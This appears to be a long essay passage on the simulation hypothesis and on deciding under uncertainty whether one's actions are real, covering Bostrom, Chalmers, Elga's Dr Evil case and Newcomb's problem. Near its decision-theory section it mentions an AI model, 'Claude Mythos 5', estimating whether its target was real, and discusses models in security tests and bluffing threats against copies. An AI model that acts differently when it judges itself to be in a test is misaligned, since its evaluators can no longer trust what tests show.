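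Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, similarly argues that experiments cannot measure the physical properties that might be as hard to determine as any problem a computer can be given. These properties therefore don't conflict with the idea that a computer could predict everything experiments can measure.

Redden's objection is correct, so the third and fourth steps are unsupported. Faizal and colleagues define a layer of reality that no algorithm can reproduce, then infer that no algorithm can reproduce reality. They argue that this layer exists partly by relying on a disputed argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognize truths no computer could prove.

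A laboratory experiment could not conclusively demonstrate such a layer either. It produces a finite list of readings, and an ordinary program can produce any finite list, even if only by storing it.

### What computer science can establish

Wolpert works from two assumptions. The first, the physical Church-Turing thesis, is that a computer with enough memory and information could calculate the future value of anything people can measure. The second, which he calls the reverse thesis, is that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program. He works out what follows if a universe satisfies them, without claiming that ours satisfies either.

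If the first thesis holds for our universe, no experiment can rule out that we live in a simulation, because some program would give exactly the results that physicists obtain, whatever they choose to measure. Null results from tests like those above can therefore exclude coarse grids or careless rendering, but they cannot prove that the universe is real. Experiments might still discover a simulation if the simulators saved computation by using a program with visible faults.

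Wolpert also proves that any universe satisfying the reverse thesis can simulate any universe satisfying the first thesis. A universe that satisfies both can therefore simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. He uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can obtain and use its own complete code, so the computer doesn't need to contain an endless series of descriptions of itself, each inside the last.

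The simulated copy would lag behind the original. If it ran a thousand times more slowly, then after a year it would have simulated just under nine hours, and the copy inside it about half a minute. Each would contain the same people doing the same things, and Wolpert argues that asking which of them are real would be meaningless.

Wolpert's result is compatible with Vazza's estimates and with Guri's proof that a perfect hypervisor is impossible, because the three rest on different assumptions. Guri's machine has a fixed amount of memory and must not cause any delay, and Vazza counts the energy that a computer would use under known physics. Wolpert allows delays and a memory that can grow without limit, and he does not ask whether anyone could build such a computer. He shows that self-simulation involves no logical contradiction, but it could still be physically impossible in our universe.

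Wolpert also uses a theorem by Henry Gordon Rice to show that many general questions about simulated universes are undecidable. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. This limits methods that must work for every universe, but it does not prevent the inhabitants of a particular universe from recognizing a particular fault.

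Finally, he shows that the universes he considers cannot all have the same prior probability. There are infinitely many of them, and they can be numbered first, second, third and so on. If each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite instead of one, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. Anyone calculating the chance that our universe is a simulation therefore has to treat some universes as more probable than others before looking at any evidence.

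## A lifetime inside a perfect simulation

A simulation without errors would pass every physical test, and someone who had always lived in it would have no earlier life to compare it with. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in his book *Reality+* (2022) that nobody can know they are not in such a simulation. He also argues that the things its inhabitants see around them would be real, which changes what it means to ask whether their actions are real.

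### Evidence that a simulator could fake

Chalmers calls people who are themselves part of the program pure sims. His argument is simplest for a biological brain connected to the simulation from outside, because nobody doubts that such a brain can be conscious. In an extract from the book, Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, it goes roughly as follows:

1. People might offer many things as evidence that they are not in a simulation, such as a forest, a cat, a friend's affection or the feel of their own body. All of these affect the brain through signals.
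2. A good enough simulation could send the brain exactly the same signals.
3. The brain would react in the same way, so everything would look and feel the same.
4. A simulator could therefore fake any such evidence.
5. So nobody can prove, or know, that they are not in a simulation.

The fourth step shows only that the probability of seeing such a forest in a simulation is above zero. The forest could still be evidence, because it stops being evidence only if it is equally probable in a simulated and an unsimulated world. Similarly, a forger could in principle copy a banknote perfectly, but a note that passes the bank's checks is still probably genuine because few forgeries pass.

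For a perfect simulation, the two probabilities are equal by definition. But someone who wonders whether they are in a simulation also has to consider faulty ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person starts with the probabilities in the second column below, that nine out of ten faulty simulations would have shown a noticeable fault by now, and that the person has never noticed one.

| Where the person lives | Probability before | Chance of noticing no fault | Probability after |
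|---|---|---|---|
| An unsimulated world | 80% | 100% | 92.5% |
| A perfect simulation | 5% | 100% | 5.8% |
| A faulty simulation | 15% | 10% | 1.7% |

The probability of being in some simulation falls from 20 to 7.5 per cent, even though a simulator could have faked every experience that lowered it. The odds of a perfect simulation against an unsimulated world stay at 1 to 16 whatever the person observes. Chalmers is therefore right that a person cannot prove they are not in a simulation, but whether they can know it depends on how probable a perfect simulation was to begin with.

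Chalmers treats evidence this way when it points towards a simulation. He says he would probably be convinced if somebody lifted the Sydney Harbour Bridge into the air, turned it upside down and showed him the world's source code, though he acknowledges that wizards in an unsimulated magical world could have staged all this. Evidence against a simulation deserves the same treatment, even though it could also be faked.

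In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a later reply to critics, Chalmers acknowledges that his case needs a second argument to show that a simulation is a serious possibility. Without one, the risk of faked evidence can't stop people from ruling a simulation out. He relies on a version of an argument that Nick Bostrom published in 2003.

### Counting simulated people

Bostrom considers civilizations that survive until they have vastly more computing power than people have today, a stage he calls posthuman. Some of them might simulate their own history, including the minds of everyone in it. Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* give Bostrom's formula for the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in such simulations:

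simulated fraction = (p × i × N) / (p × i × N + 1)

Here p is the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, i is the fraction of those interested in running such simulations, and N is the average number each interested civilization runs. The 1 represents a civilization's original, unsimulated history. Bostrom assumes that each simulation contains as many people as the original history, so the number of people cancels out.

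If one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then p × i × N is 100 and about 99 per cent of people are simulated. With the same N, the simulated fraction falls below 1 per cent only if fewer than about one in a hundred million civilizations both reach the posthuman stage and are interested in running simulations.

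Bostrom expects N to be very large. He therefore concludes that at least one of three things is true, which Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, summarizes:

- Our species is very likely to die out before it reaches the posthuman stage.
- Posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of these simulations.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

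According to Harris, Bostrom sees no basis for strongly favouring any of the three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom distinguishes his argument from traditional sceptical puzzles because his depends on factual claims about future technology.

It also depends on the assumptions that software can be conscious and that there will be enough computing power. Chalmers finds it arbitrary to assume away some obstacles and list others in the conclusion. In a summary of his book, Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, puts them all together as "sim blockers", meaning anything that would prevent simulated humanlike beings from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones. His version runs:

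1. If there are no sim blockers, most humanlike beings are simulated.
2. If most humanlike beings are simulated, we probably are too.
3. So if there are no sim blockers, we are probably simulated.

The possible blockers include the two in Bostrom's conclusion, extinction and lack of interest. Software might also be incapable of intelligence or consciousness, simulators might avoid creating conscious beings, or the simulations might need too much computing power. The appendices add that unsimulated robots or settlers on other planets could have humanlike experiences and outnumber the simulated people. We could also be the only humanlike beings in the galaxy and never build any simulations. Chalmers thinks there is at least about a 25 per cent chance that we are in a simulation.

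Max Tegmark objects that we know essentially nothing about the computing resources of a universe that might contain ours. Chalmers answers that if our universe can support simulations, then any universe that contains ours can support them too. His answer shows that the outer universe can support simulations, but not that its inhabitants run enough of them for most people to be simulated.

### Whether anyone would build so many

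Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubted that a simulator could give a biological brain the experience of a skateboard crash, also thinks two of the sim blockers probably hold. He doubts that software can have humanlike experiences, and that anyone would create simulated people in huge numbers. He asks why anyone would simulate whole populations in such detail. A research project could be small and brief, and a world with this much suffering would be sadistic as entertainment. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use captive humans as a power supply, but they would have to put in energy as food to get electricity out.

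Chalmers replies that scientists would have a strong motive if simulating universes took few resources, because they could compare worlds with different laws of nature. He also points out that his conclusion already allows for beings who could simulate universes but choose not to. The conclusion therefore survives the objection, but the 25 per cent figure is still open to it. Godfrey-Smith objects that the argument should show that our own picture of the world makes simulations likely, and that it loses much of its force whenever someone has to say "who knows why they'd do it?"

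Godfrey-Smith next questions the idea of a perfect copy of a brain. Two neurons that fire together in the brain might fire a thousandth of a second apart in the copy. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how small such a difference must be for the copy to count as perfect, because copies are only more or less similar. Chalmers answers that he needs only humanlike minds, not perfect copies of actual people. Brains are noisy, so they cannot depend on exact timing in any case.

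In his rejoinder, Godfrey-Smith says this misses his point, which was about a common argument that software can be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If the person behaves exactly as before and never reports that their experience is fading, it is hard to believe that their experience has faded. Godfrey-Smith thinks the behaviour would change, slightly at first and then more. Chalmers says small changes don't matter as long as the person remains humanlike and doesn't report anything as strange as fading experience.

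They also disagree about what consciousness depends on. Godfrey-Smith bets that it involves electrical oscillations across large parts of the brain as well as signals between individual neurons. A computer could calculate these oscillations without having any. Chalmers replies that the parts of a computer do affect one another, and can reproduce the pattern of the oscillations at some level of abstraction. No one yet knows whether that level is what matters for consciousness.

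Chalmers suggests that even a sceptic should give a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible, and a 10 per cent chance that someone will create many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith accepts the 10 per cent for possibility, but he thinks the chance that anyone would create the billions of detailed lives the argument needs is far below 1 per cent. If he put that chance at one in a million, the result would be one in ten million. Most of the gap between the two philosophers therefore comes from their views about whether simulators would have the resources and the desire to create so many lives.

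### Suspecting one's own memories

Bostrom's argument relies on beliefs about computers that people learned from books, teachers and experience. Godfrey-Smith points out that someone who suspects they are in a simulation should also suspect that their memories are false and their background knowledge worthless. The simulators could regularly replace people's memories, as the captors do in the film *Dark City*.

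Chalmers took this to mean that the simulation hypothesis undermines itself. Godfrey-Smith denies that he meant this, and instead compares simulations to Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains with false memories that some physical theories predict will form by chance in an infinite space. Sean Carroll, whom Chalmers follows, argues that nobody can stably believe they are a Boltzmann brain, because the belief discredits the physics that led to it. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this reply restores ordinary confidence, but says that if it works against Boltzmann brains, it should work against simulations too.

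Chalmers distinguishes people in an ordinary simulation from Boltzmann brains, whose memories are of events that never happened. He thinks people in a simulation can have accurate memories and good scientific theories of the world they live in. Godfrey-Smith asks why they should trust memories controlled by hidden agents with unknown motives.

Whether a simulation's inhabitants can trust their memories and their physics depends on how it started. If it has run since the distant past, their memories record events that took place in it, and their physics describes its laws. If it started this morning with invented memories, neither is reliable, and the inhabitants have no way to check. This leaves a person without a trustworthy basis for any prior probability of being in a simulation, high or low.

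In the appendices, Chalmers tries to avoid the problem by considering both possibilities. If our evidence about computing power is sound, then by Bostrom's argument we are probably in a simulation. If the evidence is badly misleading, he says, the most likely reason is that we are in a simulation. The second claim is weak, because experts can be badly wrong about future computers without anyone deceiving them.

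### Knowing without being able to tell

Other critics dispute the second premise, that we are probably simulated if most humanlike beings are. Chalmers supports this premise with a principle of indifference: if I am certain that a fraction x of all beings with exactly my experiences are simulated, I should have confidence x that I am simulated.

Adam Elga tests this principle with a thought experiment. Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The Earth's defenders create ten exact duplicates of him, each with the same experiences, and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. By the principle, he should think he is ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original, so he should not press the button. Many philosophers disagree and think the original has some reason to believe he is the original.

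In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Brian Weatherson argues that people with specific information about whether they belong to a group should rely on it rather than on how common the group is. This can help people tell whether they are simulated only if their information includes more than their experiences, because a person in a perfect simulation and an unsimulated person have exactly the same experiences.

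In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson denies that a person in an ordinary world and a deceived twin in a simulation must have the same evidence. A person who sees a spoon has the spoon as evidence, and may therefore know that they are not in a simulation. The twin has the same experience but no spoon, and so lacks that evidence. Christopher Peacocke argues similarly that a person who sees a cube can know that it is a cube, infer that a simulation would contain no real cubes, and so know that they are not in one.

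Chalmers replies with an example in which you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, and you happen to be looking at a real zebra. He thinks you should be 90 per cent confident it is a hologram, because your knowledge about zoos outweighs what you see. Most philosophers who share Williamson's general approach can accept this. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio takes the more radical view that you may still know it is a zebra, even though believing it would be unreasonable.

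If 1,000 visitors each look at a randomly chosen zebra and all say "that's real", about 100 of them will be right. A follower of Williamson may say that those 100 knew. But none of the visitors can use this to tell whether they are among the 100, so the view doesn't help them judge more accurately. If holograms are very rare, the visitors have little reason to doubt their eyes and can know in the ordinary way that they are looking at zebras. The same goes for simulations, so Williamson's view is most useful to people who already think simulations are rare.

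### What a lifelong brain in a vat can think

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies its experiences. He argued from the meaning of words that such a brain could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat".

On Putnam's account, a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right kind of connection to such things. An ordinary speaker has seen vats or heard about them from people who have. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has encountered only what the computer produces, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the program. The brain is not inside anything in the program, so when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false. An ordinary person who thinks the same words means a real vat, and that thought is also false.

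The argument does not cover a brain put in a vat last night. That brain learned the word "vat" from real vats, so it can think truly that it is in one. A brain that has always been in a vat might also describe its situation more generally, as "something outside everything I have ever encountered produces my experiences". And someone who accepts that "I am a brain in a vat" is false whoever thinks it still doesn't know whether their own word "vat" refers to real vats or to parts of a program.

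Putnam gives a good reason to think that if someone has spent their whole life in a simulation, their words are about the simulated world. Chalmers's realism takes this further.

### Real actions in a simulated world

According to Chalmers, physics identifies a thing by what it does. A photon is whatever plays the photon's role, which includes travelling at the speed of light and affecting electrons in certain ways. In a simulated world, digital entities play that role, so photons there are digital entities. The same reasoning applies to water and valves. People who have spent their lives in a perfect simulation are therefore right about most everyday matters, and are mistaken only if they believe that nothing digital underlies the things around them.

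This affects whether an inhabitant's actions are real. The definition used for the waterworks counts only an action's effects on the things the action is about. A trainee who presses "close valve 4" means a valve in the plant outside, but someone who has always lived in the simulation means the valve they have always dealt with. When they press the button, that valve closes and the town loses its water, so the action is real in their world even though its effects stay inside the simulation. Discovering the computer would give them no reason to leave the town without water.

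| Who acts | What the action is about | Whether the action reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A trainee at a simulator | A valve in the plant outside | No |
| A lifelong inhabitant of a perfect simulation | A valve in the simulated world | Yes |
| Someone moved into a simulation last night without knowing it | A valve in the world they left | No |
| An inhabitant of a simulation of one city, who writes to a friend abroad | The friend | No, because nobody is there |

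Terry Horgan rejects this realism. He thinks people are directly acquainted with space through experience, and that nothing in a computer has the spatial properties a lifelong brain in a vat would attribute to its surroundings. Chalmers answers that physics has already shown that space differs from how it appears. Nobody concludes from relativity that tables have no size, and he sees no reason to conclude that they have none if we live in a simulation.

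Other people's minds are a harder problem. Grace Helton (2023), in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, considers what it would mean if only one person in a simulation had a mind and everyone else merely behaved as if they did. Chalmers agrees that such a simulation would be very bad for its inhabitant, and that his argument about photons does not extend to consciousness, because he doesn't think consciousness consists in playing a role. Simulators might prefer to build such worlds, to save computation or to avoid causing suffering. In that case, closing the valve would still stop the water, but the people who lost their supply would not feel thirsty.

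### Champagne's case against virtual reality being real

Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn’t Real*, grants that a person may at any given moment be unable to tell a simulation from the real world. He argues that they still differ in five ways:

- In the real world, one thing causes another. In a simulation, a computer only makes it look that way.
- The real world is older than any machine.
- Every machine eventually fails, and whatever remains afterwards is real.
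- A living body needs food, and nobody can live on simulated food.
- A simulated tiger is a kind of technology and not a kind of tiger.

The point about food holds for people with biological bodies, since somebody outside has to feed them. A pure sim has a simulated body, which the program can sustain with simulated food. The point about failing machines also works better for connected brains, which might wake up if the computer stopped. Pure sims would stop with it, so they cannot discover the simulation by waiting for the computer to fail.

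Champagne compares a digital branch and the digital bird it "supports" to two neighbouring houses that both get electricity from the city, where neither house powers the other. But if someone cuts off one house, the other still has power, while in a good simulation the bird falls when the branch breaks. Chalmers argues that computation consists of real causal connections of this kind between parts of a physical machine.

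Champagne is probably right that any simulation needs an older world to run in, and he can reserve the word "tiger" for unsimulated animals. But an inhabitant cannot observe either difference, and neither affects whether closing the valve leaves simulated people without water. Champagne also objects that Chalmers has not shown that anyone has lived their whole life in a simulation. Chalmers does not claim to have shown this, since his realism concerns what would follow if someone had.

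### Simulations that contain too little

Chalmers's realism is less comforting if the simulation leaves out things its inhabitants care about. Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) describes a simulation of a single city. Its inhabitants are real people who have real conversations with each other, but nothing exists beyond the city's edge. Anyone who travels past the edge disappears and later returns with false memories of having been elsewhere. All news from abroad is fake. A parcel sent to a cousin on another continent reaches nobody, even if its tracking page looks convincing.

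A simulation can also cover only a short period. It could have begun on 1 April 2024, with fossils, old buildings and childhood memories already in place. An even smaller one might contain a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk for several minutes. If someone checked the sports news on a phone, the simulators could probably invent a plausible page. Such a simulation might end before its inhabitants' plans could have any effect.

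Schwitzgebel thinks small simulations are a serious possibility because they probably take fewer resources than large ones. Most simulations today are of small scenes, and models of the whole planet, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate. If the inhabitants of a simulated city noticed an inconsistency, the simulators could repair it and edit the inhabitants' memories.

Chalmers doubts that a simulation could stay small. Suppose he is in New York and remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel, who was apparently in California. If only New York is simulated, something still had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and Chalmers thinks a crude model would be easy to detect. The simulators would therefore need a detailed simulation of Schwitzgebel, and of nearly everyone else New Yorkers remember talking to. Those people would mention others in turn, until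 the simulation of one city had grown to include billions of people.

The argument shows that the simulators would have to generate the behaviour of absent people, but not that those people would have minds. Chalmers considers using language models as stand-ins, and notes that some people could not tell a model's answers from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, at least in short texts. He counts such models as detailed simulations of a sort. But if a friend in California is a stand-in that converses convincingly without being conscious, a New Yorker who phones to comfort that friend is not comforting anyone. Chalmers also sets aside simulators who alter memories and reasoning directly, because they could deceive people without simulating a world. This distinction between hypotheses is fair, but Schwitzgebel's repaired city remains possible.

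Chalmers also compares the number of people in small and large simulations. If there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, people in the large simulations would still outnumber the others by a thousand to one. By the principle of indifference, someone who knew they were in a simulation should then expect it to be large. The argument works only if one-person simulations are less than about a billion times as common as large ones. Schwitzgebel accepts the arithmetic but thinks nobody can be confident about how often simulators would run a large simulation.

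Simulators might also want to deceive people. Susan Schneider suggests that an artificial superintelligence might run a simulation full of false laws and misinformation. Chalmers replies that a simulator who wants to deceive people may not succeed. If the simulation's laws differ from those outside, its inhabitants can still be right about the laws of their own world. He accepts that they could be wrong about many particular facts, as people in an unsimulated world can be.

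Chalmers is more optimistic than Schwitzgebel about life in a simulation, but his estimates imply a higher chance that many of the people he seems to affect do not exist. Schwitzgebel puts the chance that we are in a simulation at only 0.1 to 1 per cent, and suggests 10, 50 or 90 per cent as possible values for the chance that, if we are, it is disastrously small. Multiplying the highest figures gives a 0.9 per cent chance that we live in a small simulation. Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 25 per cent. He thinks it would probably be large, but allows at least a 10 per cent chance that it would be small, which makes the chance that we live in a small simulation at least 2.5 per cent.

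## Deciding what to do when one cannot tell

An operator who has tried every practical check and still doesn't know whether the panel is live must choose whether to press the button. The right choice depends on how likely the panel is to be live and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that pressing the button is useful practice worth b if the panel is a simulator, and does harm H if the panel controls the plant. Let p be the probability that it controls the plant, and suppose that leaving the button alone gains and costs nothing. Pressing is then worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

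(1 − p) × b > p × H

Rearranged, this says that p must be below

b / (b + H)

With b = 10 and H = 1,000, the limit is 10 / 1,010, or about 1 per cent. An operator who is 95 per cent sure of being in an exercise should not press the button, because the average benefit of pressing it is 9.5 and the average harm is 50. Claude Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, which is about five times the limit with these figures.

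The operator should press only if the odds that the panel is live are below b to H, here 1 to 100. If one shift in five is live, the odds start at 1 to 4, so the operator needs evidence at least 25 times as probable at the simulator as in the plant. Two unrelated gauge lags, each four times as common at the simulator, together give a likelihood ratio of only 16.

The same figures show how much effort a further check deserves. An operator with a perfectly reliable check would press only at the simulator, and would gain (1 − p) × b on average. At p = 5 per cent, an operator without the check would not press, so the check is worth the full 9.5. At p = 0.5 per cent, the operator would press anyway, so the check is worth 5, the expected harm it prevents. The check is worth most, about 9.9, at the break-even point, and very little when the operator is almost certain either way.

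### When to treat an action as real

"If in doubt, treat it as real" is a good rule when the possible harm from acting is much larger than the benefit and waiting is safe. But sometimes waiting causes the harm. If the screen shows a tank about to overflow into a street, an operator who treats the panel as real has to close the valve.

The rule applies to the agent's actions, not to everything it observes. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed an attack that was not real, but a missile launch in response would have been. Treating the launch as real meant demanding strong evidence before ordering it, whereas treating the displayed attack as real would have meant preparing to retaliate.

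Some exercises require an action that would be harmful outside the simulation. A trainee who never touches a valve learns nothing, and a security test measures little if the model refuses to attack its assigned target. If the chance that the action is real is 0.5 per cent, pressing the button has an expected benefit of 9.95 and an expected harm of 5, so an operator who always refuses gives up an average of 4.95 each time. The people who run the exercise can make refusal unnecessary by disconnecting the panel from the plant. The operator may also be able to take a smaller step. If closing the valve slightly is worth 2 as practice and would do 10 units of harm in a real plant, the highest chance of being real at which it is still worth acting rises from 1 to about 17 per cent.

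The calculation also assumes that nobody inside the simulation gets hurt, which would be false in a perfect simulation with conscious inhabitants.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The operator can estimate p from how often exercises take place. Dr Evil, who is unsure whether he is the original or one of his ten duplicates, has no such record. In the original case, from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), he has only one duplicate, in a replica of his moon battlestation.

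In this version, Dr Evil and his duplicate both read a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which Dr Evil knows never misleads anyone. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he goes through the motions of surrendering and sparing the Earth within ten minutes, and will torture him if he does not.

Dr Evil cannot tell from his memories whether he is the original or the duplicate, because both remember the same childhood. Even if he says he doesn't care what happens to duplicates, he may be one, since the duplicate could say the same thing. Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man locked in the boot of a car who knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first time. O'Leary learns nothing about the time from remembering no earlier awakening, because he would remember none at either hour.

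Elga's indifference principle covers both cases, because it requires equal confidence between times that feel exactly alike as well as between people. It applies only within one possible world, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary life and the life of a lone brain in a vat are equally likely, a claim Elga calls absurd. It also doesn't determine how likely the waterworks operator is to be in an exercise tonight. It would apply if the operator knew that an exact duplicate was sitting at the simulator while the original sat in the plant.

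To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. Al and the duplicate wake up feeling exactly the same. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and no influence on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

1. The probability of heads is 10 per cent.
2. If Al learned that he was Al, it should stay at 10 per cent. "Tails, and I am Al" is therefore nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".
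3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again stay at 10 per cent. "Tails, and I am the duplicate" is therefore also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".

By these claims, the two possibilities with tails are equally likely. They add up to 90 per cent, so each gets 45, and the rest of the table follows:

| | I am Al | I am the duplicate | Total |
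|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Elga supports the third claim with a case in which Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. According to Elga, whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, since someone would have woken up feeling like this however it landed. If people in this position trusted their memories of being Al, they would all conclude that the coin had landed heads, and nine times out of ten they would be wrong.

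If Dr Evil is equally likely to be the original or his duplicate, holding out carries a 50 per cent risk of torture, and Elga concludes that he should surrender. But with one duplicate, surrender is better for him only if he minds torture more than giving up his plan. With ten duplicates, surrender is better even if he minds torture only a little more than a tenth as much.

### Objections to equal confidence

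Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's defence is circular. In the coma case, whoever wakes learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. His confidence in heads should therefore depend on how likely he already thought he was to be Al. If that probability is q, Bayes' rule gives

probability of heads = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q))

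This equals 10 per cent only if q is 50 per cent, which is what Elga set out to prove. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure of being Al should wake up 50 per cent confident of heads, and his beliefs are consistent. Azhar and colleagues still consider equal confidence a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough.

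Counting correct verdicts supports the default but doesn't prove it. If Al and the duplicate follow the same method, they give the same answer and exactly one of them is right, so no method can average better than 50 per cent across the two. But this average gives the two men equal weight, which someone who rejects the principle could also object to.

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), objects that the principle turns ignorance into a precise number. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces a risk, because there are good reasons to give each slot the same probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has good grounds for giving it a particular probability. Weatherson thinks Al's identity is uncertain in this sense. Al can treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same range,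 such as 20 to 80 per cent, without settling on 50.

Weatherson also answers the coma case differently. Suppose Jane knows that Mack rolled a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and she knows nothing about the horses. She then hears that Mack has won. Before the news, she had good reason to give each number a probability of one in six. Now she knows that the number rolled is also the winning horse's number, so her estimate for the die becomes as vague as her estimate for the race. Weatherson says the same happens to Al's 10 per cent probability for heads once the coin's result is tied to who Al is.

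Large numbers of duplicates cause further trouble for the principle. Weatherson imagines that Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates, tells them the same story and rolls again, doubling the number of duplicates each time until a six comes up. Someone who hears the story has a one in six chance of torture judging by the die, but a chance above one half judging by the headcount, because the last group, which is the one tortured, always contains more than half of everyone who has heard the story (one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven and so on). A defender of the principle can avoid this contradiction by giving up some standard rules for adding and averaging infinitely many probabilities, so Weatherson does not claim to have decisively refuted the principle.

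Older indifference principles, which give equal probability to any outcomes that the evidence does not distinguish, have a more basic problem. *Against Self-Location* (2024) explains that their answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a needle leans at an unknown angle between upright and flat. If all angles are equally likely, the chance that it leans less than 60 degrees from upright is two in three. If all heights of its tip are equally likely, the chance is one in two. Similarly, an operator with no evidence could give "live" and "exercise" half each, or give a third each to a live panel, a planned exercise and a feed that an intruder has replaced.

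An agent can often decide without a precise probability. If an operator can say only that p is between 2 and 60 per cent, and the break-even probability is 1 per cent, the agent should make the same choice at every value in the range. If torture is nine times as bad for Dr Evil as giving up his plan, he should surrender whenever his chance of being the duplicate is above 10 per cent, so he can decide knowing only that it lies between 20 and 80 per cent. A range from 0 to 100 per cent, which Weatherson allows, would not settle whether he should surrender.

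### Threats against copies

Elga was uncomfortable with his own conclusion because it meant that the Earth's fate might depend on a "brain race". Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each with experiences matching his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. On reading the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and should not surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr Evil could respond with millions.

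Real threats would usually be less credible, because nobody can be sure that the sender is telling the truth. But an agent that applies the break-even formula mechanically can still fall for a bluff if the threatened harm is large enough. Suppose complying with a demand would do 10 units of harm, and the sender claims that refusing will do ten billion units of harm to copies of the agent. Under the formula, the agent should comply if it thinks the threat has more than about a one in a billion chance of being true. The sender can lower that threshold as far as it likes by claiming a greater harm.

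An agent can partly protect itself by asking how much the message changes the odds. People who have made no copies can send the same message almost as easily as people who have, so a bare claim is weak evidence. Larger claims also deserve lower priors, because few people could make millions of copies. And if an agent is known to ignore such threats, others have less reason to make them. None of this helps Dr Evil once he has received the message, since he knows that the duplicate exists and that the Force will carry out its threat.

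### Choosing for the simulation and the real world together

If a plant and a simulator give the same history, an operator cannot decide to press the button only at the simulator. The operator can choose only a policy, which then applies in both places. Out of 1,000 such shifts, suppose 950 are exercises and 50 are live. A policy of always pressing yields

950 × 10 − 50 × 1,000 = −40,500

and a policy of never pressing yields zero. The operator can compare the two without knowing which kind of shift tonight's is. The comparison agrees with the break-even formula, because what the operator does at the simulator has no effect on the plant.

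In Newcomb's problem, a simulated choice can affect what happens outside. A person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is usually right has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect given that one takes it. It recommends taking only one box, since people who do usually find the million. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. It normally recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

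But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the chooser. Scott Aaronson argued early on, as Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, puts it, that the chooser leads "a double life inside the Predictor's head". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate what causal theory recommends to a chooser who thinks it equally likely that they are the simulation or the real person. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. In the real room, it gives up $1,000. The advantage of taking one box is therefore

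0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Taking one box can be better even when the chance of being the simulation is much lower than one half. With b = $1,000 and H = $1,000,000, the break-even formula gives a threshold of about one in a thousand, above which one box is better. This requires the simulated chooser to care how much money the real one gets, since the simulation itself ends with nothing.

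Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin, then fills the box at random if the coin lands heads and simulates the chooser if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the chooser should then put the chance of being simulated at one quarter or one third. Both are far above one in a thousand, so causal theory recommends taking one box on either view. Comparing the policies in advance also favours taking one box, without having to settle the dispute, because that policy earns $750,000 on average and taking both earns $251,000.

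The main decision theories therefore accept the linked choice for different reasons:

- Evidential theory recommends one box whether or not the predictor runs a simulation, because the choice is evidence of what is in the box.
- Causal theory recommends one box only if the chooser may be the simulation. The chooser then affects either the prediction or the real choice, but not both.
- Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats the chooser as deciding what a certain way of reasoning produces wherever it takes place. The decision then settles the prediction and the real choice together.

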